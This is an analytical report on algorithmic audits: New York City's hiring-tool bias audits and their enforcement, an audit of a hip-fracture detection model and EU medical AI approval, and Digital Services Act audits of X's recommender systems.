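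Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real people. Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used "test data", which the rule allows when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The rule does not define that phrase. For the remaining 9%, the researchers could not tell which data the auditor had used.

Some of the test data could not have revealed bias. In at least one audit, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores don't depend on sex or race, so about half of every group will score above the median and every impact ratio will be close to 1. The result would be the same for a fair tool and for one that rejected every woman. The auditor would have found the problem by using Kaur's positive control, which tests the method on a tool known to be biased.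 In another case, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

Historical data pooled from several employers can hide a disparity at one of them. The rule lets companies that use the same tool share an audit, provided each contributes its own records or has never used the tool. Suppose a large company selects 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, while a small one with a higher cut-off selects 50 of 100 men but only 20 of 100 women. The small company's own ratio is 0.40. The pooled data shows 550 of 1,100 men and 520 of 1,100 women selected, a ratio of 0.95. The small company can publish the 0.95, and the rule does not require the summary to say how much of the data is its own.

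Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. They also found identical results, which they call "silent duplicates", in reports from different employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of the video interview company HireVue's tools, and these audits seemed to share some underlying analyses. Pooling data across employers, which the rule permits, may explain this, but the reports did not make that clear to readers.

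The rule does not limit how old the data can be or where it comes from. Some audits from 2024 appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's audit. An employer can therefore meet the annual deadline without evidence about the past year. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect that the data in some audits did not come from New York, because of the populations it covered. They recommend restricting audit data to the last 12 months and to hiring relevant to the city.

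In 86% of the audits, the researchers also could not find the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires its disclosure. In 62%, they could not identify the job, which the law does not require employers to disclose. Without knowing the job or the tool's version number, a reader who sees a ratio rise from 0.75 to 0.85 cannot tell whether the vendor improved the tool or the employer used it to fill a different job.

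### Results under the four-fifths rule

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. When they looked separately at each audit's results for sex, for race and for combinations of the two, 23% of these sets of results included a ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, the tool selected a group of non-white applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate for a white group. The other sets with a low ratio showed no clear pattern.

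Wright and colleagues reported a much more favourable result from 13 different reports, in which only 9 of 386 ratios, or about 2%, were below 0.8. The two findings differ partly because Wright and colleagues counted ratios, while the 53% is a share of audits. If 2% of ratios are low and they are spread at random, about 40% of audits with 23 ratios will contain at least one low ratio. Some low ratios could also arise by chance across so many comparisons, especially in small groups. The 53% therefore does not mean that half of the tools discriminate.

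Auditors do not all calculate the impact ratio the same way. By definition it cannot exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio that did. Most of these came from DCI Consulting Group's audits of HireVue tools, in which the comparison group was not always the one with the highest rate. Dividing by a lower rate raises every ratio, which makes the results look better. If three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 45%, the third has a ratio of 0.75 compared with the first, but 0.90 compared with the second.

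Missing applicants create much more uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, the auditor reported that the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. To find out how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits for each group's selection rate (SR). If *n* people in the group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants are unknown, then

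*s*/(*n* + *x*) ≤ SR ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*)

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. In the example with 40 unknown applicants, the women's selection rate lies between 40/140 and 80/140, or 29% and 57%. Dividing by the men's rate of 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.57 and 1.14. Slightly more extreme ratios are possible, such as the 0.56 in the table above, because the method leaves the men's rate unchanged.

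Using these limits, the researchers found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. The limits assume that the unknown applicants all belong to one group, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. They also doubt this assumption, because people who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it. The percentages show that many of the audits cannot establish whether a tool meets the four-fifths rule, but they do not estimate how many tools violate it.

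The published audits may also overrepresent favourable results. In interviews for a related study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that removed a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool in the city. An employer has a reason to withhold such a report, because someone suing it for discrimination could use the figures as evidence, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines.

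Some claims about these audits go well beyond the evidence. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. In another audit, based entirely on test data, a dashboard showed every result in green. BABL AI declared that a tool had "passed" even though the sex or race of most applicants was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which BABL AI had failed a tool. It may still have failed some, since clients can decide not to publish a failure.

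### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The objective was to find out whether the department had an effective system for enforcing the law. The Comptroller's staff did not test any hiring tools.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the Comptroller's staff interviewed officials at the department, the city's technology office and its human rights commission, and read the department's policies and complaint records. The staff also tested two controls, the handling of complaints and the department's review of published audits. Timko and Schmidt both work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits.

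To test the first, they called 311, the city's hotline, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of these calls never reached the department. The hotline often referred callers to other agencies, and referred one to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Most of the calls did not appear in the records as complaints about hiring tools.

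The results of the test calls mattered because the department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, yet it had received very few and had not investigated why. An official who read only the complaint records might have concluded that employers were obeying the law. The calls showed that those records were unreliable, which interviews and documents alone might not have revealed.

For the second test, the Comptroller's staff repeated the department's review of 32 companies with published audits. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the company had posted the results properly. The department has not fully investigated them, but if all 17 are real, it missed at least 16.

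DLA Piper reports that the department had a formal workbook for such reviews but did not use it, and did not consult the technology office, which could have helped with the statistics. The department also took the 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the ACLU, so every company it reviewed had published an audit that outsiders could find. The review could not uncover employers that had published nothing, and publishing nothing is probably the easiest way to avoid the law.

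The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective". The evidence supports this conclusion well, because both tests measured what the department did and found serious failures. It does not show how many employers violate the law or how many hiring tools are biased.

### The department's reply and developments in 2026

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it depended on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is unconvincing because a department that waits for complaints, and does not receive most of them, would see little evidence even if violations were common. Job seekers also cannot complain about a tool they do not know about, and an employer that ignores the law will probably not notify them that it uses one.

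According to Timko and Schmidt, the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to clarify its instructions for complaints, train staff, track each case from start to finish, and consult the technology office when it reviews audits. It also promised to check whether employers renew their audits every year, and to use interviews, demonstrations of the tools and system documents in its investigations.

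The department refused to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it said it might look at some of those. The Comptroller found that the law lets the department investigate on its own initiative but that it rarely does so. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives it no such power.

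Demonstrations would let the department see the tools working, but a vendor can choose cases on which its tool performs well. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest a stronger check, in which regulators would run a small random sample of audited systems together with the developers and auditors to see whether the data submitted for each audit matches what the system does. This would let the city detect invented or selected data without repeating every audit.

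The department has become more active in general since then. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client note from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission. The firm expects more aggressive enforcement. That forecast covers all of the department's work, but more staff will improve the bias audits only if some of them check the audits' data and calculations.

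The City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The department's web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists three employer failures that people can report: not ensuring that an audit took place, not posting a summary, and not giving notice. It does not list a low impact ratio.

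## An audit of a fracture-detection model, and the approval of medical AI in Europe

Auditors of New York's hiring tools calculate ratios that the city prescribes. Some auditors of medical AI work without a fixed list of measurements and look for ways a system could harm patients. In 2022, researchers used this approach to audit a model that detects hip fractures and found serious failures despite its excellent overall results. To sell such a model in the EU, a company needs official approval, whose objective is to establish whether the product meets legal requirements.

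### How a medical algorithmic audit works

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapted Raji and colleagues' five stages for hospitals as well as developers. Auditors aim to find the worst mistake a system could make. They also count a correct answer as an error if the model reached it for a bad reason. For example, a skin cancer model might respond to the marks surgeons draw on the skin, and would then be likely to miss a cancer that nobody had marked.

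The auditors first write down the system's intended use and intended impact. The fracture model is meant to find breaks near the top of the thigh bone, so that the hospital can admit the patient to an orthopaedic team and order more imaging if necessary. The intended impact includes faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. If another hospital used the same model for a different purpose, its auditors would have to consider different harms.

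Next, the auditors trace how images reach the model and what staff do with the result, and list possible failures, as in Raji and colleagues' procedure. They also score each risk for severity and frequency. In the fracture audit, severity ran from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). Liu and colleagues warn against treating the combined score as a measure of safety.

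The auditors then collect documents, data and earlier test results. Liu and colleagues give the full training data a low priority, because a model can make almost no errors on the data it learned from and still perform badly in a hospital. They also think auditors can get most of the benefit of white-box access by submitting new cases and seeing the outputs, though Casper and colleagues would disagree.

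The first of three kinds of test is error analysis, in which experts look at every known mistake to find out what the cases have in common and whether any mistake is surprising. The second is subgroup testing, which compares performance between groups of patients, such as age groups, or between types of case that matter for the task. One model for detecting a collapsed lung had an overall score of 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.94 on x-rays that showed a chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition, but only 0.77 on the others, which came from the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

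In adversarial tests, auditors change the inputs or collect difficult cases to provoke failures. Researchers used such tests to show that a COVID-19 model could be misled by the position of a patient's shoulders and by the letters that mark left and right on an x-ray.

Finally, the auditors recommend what to do about the failures and plan the next audit. A developer can retrain the model or narrow its intended use. A hospital usually cannot change the model, but it can have a doctor check the results, exclude some patients or stop using it. Liu and colleagues point out that excluded patients could receive worse care. They also suggest that everyone involved agree in advance on the level of performance below which the hospital must switch the system off.

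Liu and colleagues leave open who should carry out the audit, since few clinicians have the training. They favour a joint effort by developers and users, which gives the auditors more knowledge of the system but less independence from its developers.

### Testing the fracture model against radiologists

Gale, Carneiro and colleagues introduced the model in *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (2017). All five of them later took part in the audit, so it was not independent. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues published the results in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022), alongside Liu and colleagues' method. They knew of no earlier published audit of a medical AI system.

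The team had trained the model on 45,786 hip images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. To compare it with doctors, they selected images of 200 hips with fractures and 200 without from other patients in the hospital's emergency department. Follow-up scans and surgical records helped to establish which hips had fractures. Five radiologists read the same images on diagnostic screens, without clinical information about the patients.

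The main measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fracture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy hip. The model's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. The team used a threshold of 0.62 to turn the model's scores into decisions. At that threshold, the model found 95.5% of the fractures (its sensitivity) and cleared 99.5% of the healthy hips (its specificity), and no doctor in the study did better on either measure.

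The size of the model's advantage depends on how one counts the doctors' uncertain answers. The doctors could answer "definitely fracture" or "likely fracture, needs further imaging". In the main analysis, the team counted only the first as finding a fracture, because the model is meant to save patients from further imaging. When the team counted both, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, with a 95% confidence interval that includes the model's 0.994.

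Half of the test images showed a fracture, compared with about 14% of the hips in the emergency department. At that lower rate, the model found 94.5% of fractures and correctly ruled out a fracture in 99.1% of healthy hips. Among 1,000 hips, it would miss about 8 of the 140 fractures and raise about 8 false alarms.

### Failures behind the accuracy

The team also tested the model, without retraining it, on 81 hips from Stanford University's hospital in California.

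| Test images | Threshold | Fractures found | Healthy hips cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, 400 hips | 0.62 | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Stanford, 81 hips | 0.62 | 75.0% | 100% |
| Stanford, same 81 hips | 0.0001, chosen afterwards | 97.4% | 87.8% |

At the original threshold, the model missed 10 of Stanford's 40 fractures. Even with so few cases, chance is unlikely to explain the drop in sensitivity, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded that the drop would make the model "clinically unusable" there.

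The AUC was still 0.980, so it barely reflected the problem. AUC measures only whether fractures score higher than healthy hips, and does not depend on the threshold. Suppose a model scored every fracture 0.9 and every healthy hip 0.1 in Adelaide, but 0.5 and 0.01 at Stanford. Its AUC would be a perfect 1 at both hospitals, yet at a threshold of 0.62 the model would miss every fracture at Stanford.

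A new threshold restored the sensitivity but caused five false alarms among 41 healthy hips. The team chose the threshold and measured its results on the same images, so the model would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. A hospital would need one set of local images to choose a threshold and another to test it.

In the error analysis, a radiologist examined the model's ten mistakes on the 400 Adelaide images and noticed that several of the hips had abnormal bones. The team then searched all 400 images for abnormal bones and found six cases, with either severe deformities or Paget's disease, which changes the structure of bone. The model was wrong about three of the six, an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall.

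Three errors in six cases are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, and it could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. If the ten errors had fallen at random, three or more would have landed in a given group of six about once in 4,600 times. This figure overstates the evidence, because the team chose the group after seeing the errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say that the audit was meant to discover possible failures, not to prove them statistically. They could have followed up this one by searching for abnormal bones among the other 4,177 hips in their validation data. They would have found about 60 more cases if these were equally common there.

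The model also missed a badly displaced fracture that a person would easily have seen. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced the model suggested that it followed the inner edge of the bone and often ignored breaks in the outer edge, which may explain the miss. But such maps can mislead, and the team drew no firm conclusion from a single case.

The team found nothing it considered abnormal in the planned subgroup tests, but one result deserved more attention than it got. On the nine subtle fractures, the model's AUC was 0.964, compared with 0.982 for the radiologists. This was the only type of fracture on which the model did worse than they did. Nine cases are too few to be sure of the difference, but it would matter because subtle fractures are the main reason the first x-ray doesn't lead to a diagnosis in up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture. A tool that helps mostly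 with obvious fractures would be less useful than its overall accuracy suggests.

### What the evidence supports about deployment

The evidence clearly supports not using the model at Stanford with the Adelaide threshold. It also justifies extra checks on patients with abnormal bones until the model has been tested on more of them. Liu and colleagues suggest excluding patients with deformities if further monitoring confirms the problem.

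The study cannot show whether patients would be better off with the model, because no doctor used it to treat anyone. A doctor might notice the displaced fracture that the model missed, or might trust the model and send the patient home. The team planned a randomised trial to measure the effect in practice.

The results also do not extend to patients with metal implants. The team excluded their images, which covered 27% of the hips in the Adelaide records, because it considered fractures after hip surgery a distinct kind of injury. The team had no data on race or ethnicity, and the article reports no adversarial test, so other failures may remain.

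### Later tools for auditing clinical AI

More recent work automates parts of the testing. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) presents ModelAuditor, an AI agent that looks for failures that arise when the data changes after a model's release, as it did between Adelaide and Stanford. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) focuses on adversarial tests of models that make predictions from patient records. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed six such audits across three model designs and two datasets in about 25 minutes. The paper estimates that a manual audit would take weeks. Someone must still adapt the task for each new clinical model.

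A quick audit is practical to repeat, which matters because a model's performance can deteriorate without any change to its code. *Toward universal representations of the living* describes models for acute kidney injury that continued to rank patients well by risk while their risk estimates became less accurate. It recommends regularly checking the ranking, the accuracy of the estimates and the number of alerts staff receive. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* extends subgroup tests to equipment, such as scanners from different manufacturers. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues could not test the fracture model this way because the Adelaide records did not identify the x-ray machines.

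### Two ways to assess conformity

Conformity assessment is the check that a product meets EU requirements before anyone may sell it. For high-risk systems, the AI Act's requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act has two procedures for checking that a system meets them.

Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements and confirms that it developed the system as documented. No outsider has to examine the system before it goes on sale, although authorities can investigate later. This procedure covers most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, so the provider of the bank's loan model could approve it without an outside auditor.

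The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose. Its powers widen in four steps:

1. **Documents:** It examines the quality management system, much as a certifier does under ISO/IEC 42001, and the system's technical documentation, including test reports.
2. **Datasets:** Where its task requires it, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data.
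3. **Further tests:** It can ask the provider for more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself.
4. **The trained model:** It can examine the model and its parameters only if this is necessary, all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it has given reasons for the request.

In the third step, the notified body moves from indirect verification to direct assessment, in Lam and colleagues' terms. It does not have to assess the system directly if it is satisfied with the provider's own tests. If the training data does not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

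### How the AI Act joins the medical device procedure

Medical AI already needs approval under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which governs the sale of medical devices. Software that helps doctors diagnose patients generally falls into a risk class that requires assessment by a notified body, so the fracture model's developers could not choose internal control.

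Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the developer follows the device procedure and the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of it, so the Act does not add a second approval. The notified body can use the powers over data, tests and models described above. The amendment also makes clear that the notified body must assess the quality management system that the AI Act requires, which a company can combine with its existing system for devices.

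A notified body for medical devices may assess the AI requirements if the authorities have checked that it has the necessary competence. It must also apply for designation under the AI Act. The amendment set these dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the Act with product rules |
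| 2 December 2027 | Requirements start for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing device notified bodies to apply for designation under the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements start for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

The EU postponed the requirements partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then. That standard covers quality management, so notified bodies still have no harmonised standard under the Act for testing a model's accuracy.

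A company that lawfully sells its first copy of a fracture model before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model under the device rules alone until it makes a significant change to the design. A private hospital could therefore buy the model in 2031 without anyone having assessed it against the AI Act. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The device rules are changing too. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) sets uniform procedures for notified bodies. According to Mondaq's *EU implements new rules on uniform procedural requirements for notified body assessments*, these bodies had interpreted the existing procedures differently. A larger reform, the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), is still under negotiation. It would move medical devices to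 the part of the AI Act's product list where most of the Act does not apply directly. The 2026 amendment has already moved machinery there.

RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's proposal. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that Parliament would vote in December. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' position would lead to fewer independent checks. Its members have a commercial interest in such checks, but the concern is relevant here because the further tests in the third step depend on those checks.

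### Would approval have exposed the failures?

Suppose the developers had applied to sell the fracture model across Europe with only the Adelaide results. The AI Act requires test data that represents the intended patients and takes account of the places where people will use the system. Images from one Australian hospital would hardly meet this requirement, so the notified body would have good reason to ask for a test elsewhere.

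Such a test would not necessarily expose the fall in sensitivity. The Act does not set a number of hospitals or a minimum sensitivity, or require the threshold to stay the same. The developers could report the AUC of 0.980 from a second hospital, or choose a new threshold there and report only the improved result. Exposing the failure would then depend on the notified body asking, as a competent one would, how many fractures the model missed at the threshold the developers planned to sell it with.

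The procedure would be less likely to uncover the problem with abnormal bones. The Act calls for developers to describe performance for particular patient groups where appropriate, but someone first has to think of the group. The researchers' planned subgroup tests did not include Paget's disease, and they found the problem only because a radiologist looked at each mistake. A notified body could request the same review as a custom test, but the Act does not specifically require it. The test would also need enough cases. By the rule of three, finding no errors in about 30 patients with abnormal bones would show only that the error rate was below roughly 10%.

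A notified body might not read the fracture model's full technical file before approval. For many medium-risk devices, the rules let it examine the files of only a representative sample of a company's products. If the company also sold a model for wrist fractures, the notified body might examine that model's file instead.

Access to the trained model would have made little difference. The team found the fall in sensitivity and the problem with abnormal bones by comparing the model's outputs with the correct diagnoses. Only the heat maps depended on the model's internals, and they provided the weakest evidence. To repeat these comparisons, the notified body would have needed suitable images, a radiologist and time. Its power to demand further tests therefore matters more in this case than its power to inspect parameters. A hospital that buys an approved model should still test the supplier's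 threshold on its own x-rays before relying on it.

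## Yearly audits of large online platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires audits of services that people already use, whereas a notified body examines a medical device before it goes on sale. Every year, an outside auditor must decide whether each of the largest online platforms and search engines obeys the Act, including its rules on recommender systems, the algorithms that choose and rank what users see. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, for breaking three of the Act's rules, so readers can compare the opinions of X's auditors with a regulator's findings.

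### What Article 37 requires

The duty falls on services that the Commission has designated as "very large" because at least 45 million people in the EU use them each month. Under Article 37 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the auditor must state whether the company complied and describe what she examined and how. The company chooses the auditor, pays for the audit, and must provide access to all relevant data and premises. The law also sets conditions for the auditing firm's independence:

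- It cannot have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must not do so in the 12 months after.
- It cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee cannot depend on the result.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets detailed rules for these audits. The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty:

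| Conclusion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Positive | The company complied |
| Positive with comments | The company complied, but the auditor comments on the benchmarks it used or suggests improvements that do not affect the conclusion |
| Negative | The company did not comply |

All three conclusions require reasonable assurance, and an auditor who cannot reach that level has to explain why. The auditor then gives an overall opinion in the same three terms. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so the result is the same whether the platform broke one rule or all of them.

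If the opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends measures, and the company has one month to respond with an implementation report. It can reject a recommendation, but must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken.

### Planning around three risks

Before she begins, the auditor has to estimate the audit risk for each duty, which is the risk that she reaches the wrong conclusion. The Regulation tells her to consider three components:

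- **Inherent risk:** the risk that the company breaks the rule because of the nature of its service, the way people use it, or the rule itself.
- **Control risk:** the risk that the company's own controls fail to prevent or correct a misstatement, meaning an error or omission in what it gives the auditor.
- **Detection risk:** the risk that the auditor misses a misstatement.

Auditing textbooks multiply them:

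audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the auditor estimates inherent risk at 0.8 and control risk at 0.5, and will accept an audit risk of 5%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125, which means her own work can miss an existing problem no more than one time in eight.

For some duties, the auditor can turn this into a sample size. For example, platforms must give users a reason when they remove a post. Suppose she wants to detect whether a platform fails to do so in 1% of removals. By the formula used for the bank's clean pairs, she needs 207 randomly chosen removals to keep the chance of missing every such failure below 0.125. She would need more testing if the company had no working controls, because control risk would be 1 and detection risk could be at most 0.0625, which requires 276 removals.

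These numbers are hard to justify for a recommender system. An inherent risk of 0.8 means that 80 out of 100 comparable services would break the rule if they had no controls to prevent it. But only about two dozen services fall under Article 37, they differ greatly, and nobody has a reliable record of which ones complied. Control risk is also hard to estimate when engineers keep changing the system.

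The auditor also needs to know what counts as a failure. She can count removals without a reason, but the Act does not specify how much harm to "civic discourse" a recommender may cause before the company breaks the law. Without such a limit, she has no failure rate to use in place of the 1%.

Another problem is that multiplying the risks understates the audit risk if the auditor and the company have the same blind spots. If X's engineers monitor only the average user and the auditor works from their logs, both will miss harm that affects only a small group of teenagers. If half the problems that get past the controls are also invisible to the auditor, and she misses one in eight of the rest, her detection risk is about 56%. The audit risk is then 22.5% rather than the 5% she planned.

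The Regulation's definitions do not fit the formula well either, because inherent risk concerns breaking the law, whereas control risk and detection risk concern misstatements. A company that accurately described a harmful recommender to its auditor would have made no misstatement, but it might still be breaking the law. The three risks are useful for deciding where to look hardest, but multiplying them gives a false impression of precision.

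### When auditors have to test an algorithm

For every duty, the auditor must test the company's internal controls and carry out "substantive analytical procedures", in which she analyses information such as logs to judge whether the company complied. These procedures can be less direct than the substantive tests in the bank example, because she may never run the system. Under the Regulation, she must test compliance directly only if she has reasonable doubts or considers such tests necessary.

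The Regulation's preamble, which explains the rules but creates no duties of its own, states that methods for auditing algorithms should include tests, such as reproducing the company's accuracy figures, running the system in a simulated environment, or collecting data from the live service. If a system personalises its results, the auditor should sample from the different groups of users this creates, or state and justify the margin of error.

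The auditor has to base her criteria on the benchmarks that the company uses to monitor its own compliance. She can criticise a weak benchmark in her comments, but she still depends on the auditee's own specifications, a dependence that worried Benbouzid and colleagues. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts the publication of such benchmarks, which at least lets outsiders see how strict each company is with itself, among the useful disclosures in the first reports.

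### Two audits of X's recommender systems

The consulting firm FTI audited X for the year to 23 August 2024 (X's *Independent Audit*, 2024). X then hired the accounting firm BDO to audit the period from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. The table compares FTI's conclusions with those in BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025).

| Duty | FTI | BDO |
|---|---|---|
| 27.1: Set out the main parameters of recommender systems in the terms and conditions | Positive with comments | Positive |
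| 27.2: Explain which criteria matter most, and why | Negative | Positive |
| 27.3: Let users switch between the available options | Positive | Positive |
| 38.1: Offer an option without profiling for each recommender | Positive with comments | Positive |
| 34.1: Assess the service's systemic risks | Positive with comments | No conclusion |
| 34.2: Consider how recommenders and other factors affect those risks | Negative | No conclusion |
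| 34.3: Keep the supporting documents for three years | No conclusion | Positive |
| 35.1: Reduce the risks | Negative | No conclusion |

Neither auditor published clear criteria for the recommender duties. Under the heading for criteria, FTI lists the kinds of evidence it used, such as written statements, internal documents and interviews. BDO copies the law and adds that it applied no materiality threshold, the size at which an error would affect the conclusion. Readers must infer each auditor's requirements from what it accepted or rejected.

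For Article 27.2, FTI found that X's public page did not make clear which criteria mattered most. It recommended that X name three for an early ranking stage: how much users had engaged with a post, how much a given user had engaged with the post's author, and how credible the author was. FTI also asked X for its analysis of the criteria's relative importance, but X did not provide it.

A year later, BDO questioned staff, looked at the section on parameters and the public documentation, and recorded that the required explanations were there. BDO did not specify which criteria X named. The two reports do not give enough detail to tell whether X improved its page or BDO accepted a vaguer explanation.

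Neither auditor describes an experiment to check whether the published criteria determine the ranking. An auditor could run one in X's test environment by changing one signal at a time, such as the author's credibility, and recording how far each post moves. FTI had planned substantive testing for Article 27.1 but cut it back because X's experts were unavailable. It still gave a conclusion of "positive" in the report's summary table and "positive with comments" in the detailed section.

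BDO's best evidence concerns Article 27.3. BDO opened the home timeline and confirmed that users could switch between the "For You" and "Following" tabs. This small test directly addresses the duty. For Article 38.1, FTI found that one recommender had lacked an option without profiling until very recently, and FTI had not had time to test the new option. The law requires such an option for every recommender, so a positive conclusion was generous.

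The auditors' published entries on the recommender duties give no sample sizes. Some passages are blacked out, and BDO covers its sampling methods in a separate appendix. The European Commission requires auditors to justify their sample sizes in the report, and readers need the numbers to judge the evidence for each conclusion.

### Inspecting the risk assessment

FTI read X's 2023 risk assessment and interviewed people who had worked on it. Its most convincing criticism concerns the sale of illegal products. X had listed five risks and five controls, but the controls did not correspond to particular risks. X then halved its risk rating without explaining why. An auditor can find such a fault by careful reading alone. It is good evidence that the assessment was poor, but it does not show how many illegal products people sell on X.

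FTI also examined "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", a policy under which X leaves some posts up but limits their spread. X treated the policy only as a safeguard. FTI argued that leaving the posts up could itself create risks, which X should have assessed. X said it had a separate document assessing risks from its use of data, but FTI never saw it.

Some of FTI's conclusions do not match its findings. It wrote that X had been "non-compliant" with Article 34.1 because the assessment was late, but its conclusion was "positive with comments", which the Regulation reserves for companies that complied. For Article 34.3, FTI could not verify that X had kept the supporting documents and reached no conclusion, but it wrote in its summary that X does not keep them.

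BDO's positive conclusion on Article 34.3 is also puzzling. BDO recorded that X had preserved the risk assessment for at least three years after completing it, but X finished its first assessment in September 2023, less than two years before the audit period ended. BDO could have confirmed only that X still had the document and planned to keep it.

### Why BDO reached no conclusion on ten duties

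BDO declined to judge compliance with ten duties because the Commission had opened formal proceedings on them. It said it had too little information about the Commission's reasons or the standards behind the proceedings to identify all the risks or design adequate tests.

In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) connects this decision with guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence an auditor has not seen. In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok also withheld conclusions on the risk duties. Albert thinks auditors also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

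The group's argument is strongest for the risk duties, because the law sets no clear standard for them, and weaker for duties that an auditor can test by using the service. The Regulation also treats outside signs of a problem as grounds for doubt and requires tests where the auditor has doubts, so an open investigation is a good reason to test more. In July 2024, before BDO's audit period began, the Commission had already sent X preliminary findings on three of the relevant articles, with its reasons.

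BDO did cite the 2023 risk assessment, along with other evidence, when it concluded that X protected minors adequately. FTI had reached a negative conclusion on that duty because X generally accepted whatever age users entered.

BDO gave X a negative overall opinion but said it would have been "positive with comments" if not for the ten missing conclusions. Under the Regulation, an overall opinion is negative only if at least one conclusion is negative. FTI gave its negative opinion because it had found breaches, whereas BDO gave one because it had been unable to judge.

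For another 14 duties, BDO could check only the design of X's procedures, because nothing had happened during the period to put them into use. For example, no crisis had required X to follow its crisis procedure. X (2025) notes in its implementation report that BDO concluded "positive with comments" on one of these duties, which concerns out-of-court disputes, but recommended no measures.

### The Commission's decision against X

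The European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, according to Bellissens (2026). In its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the Commission found that X had breached three articles that FTI had also examined.

| Duty | FTI | BDO | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.1: Do not deceive or manipulate users through design | Negative | No conclusion | Breach |
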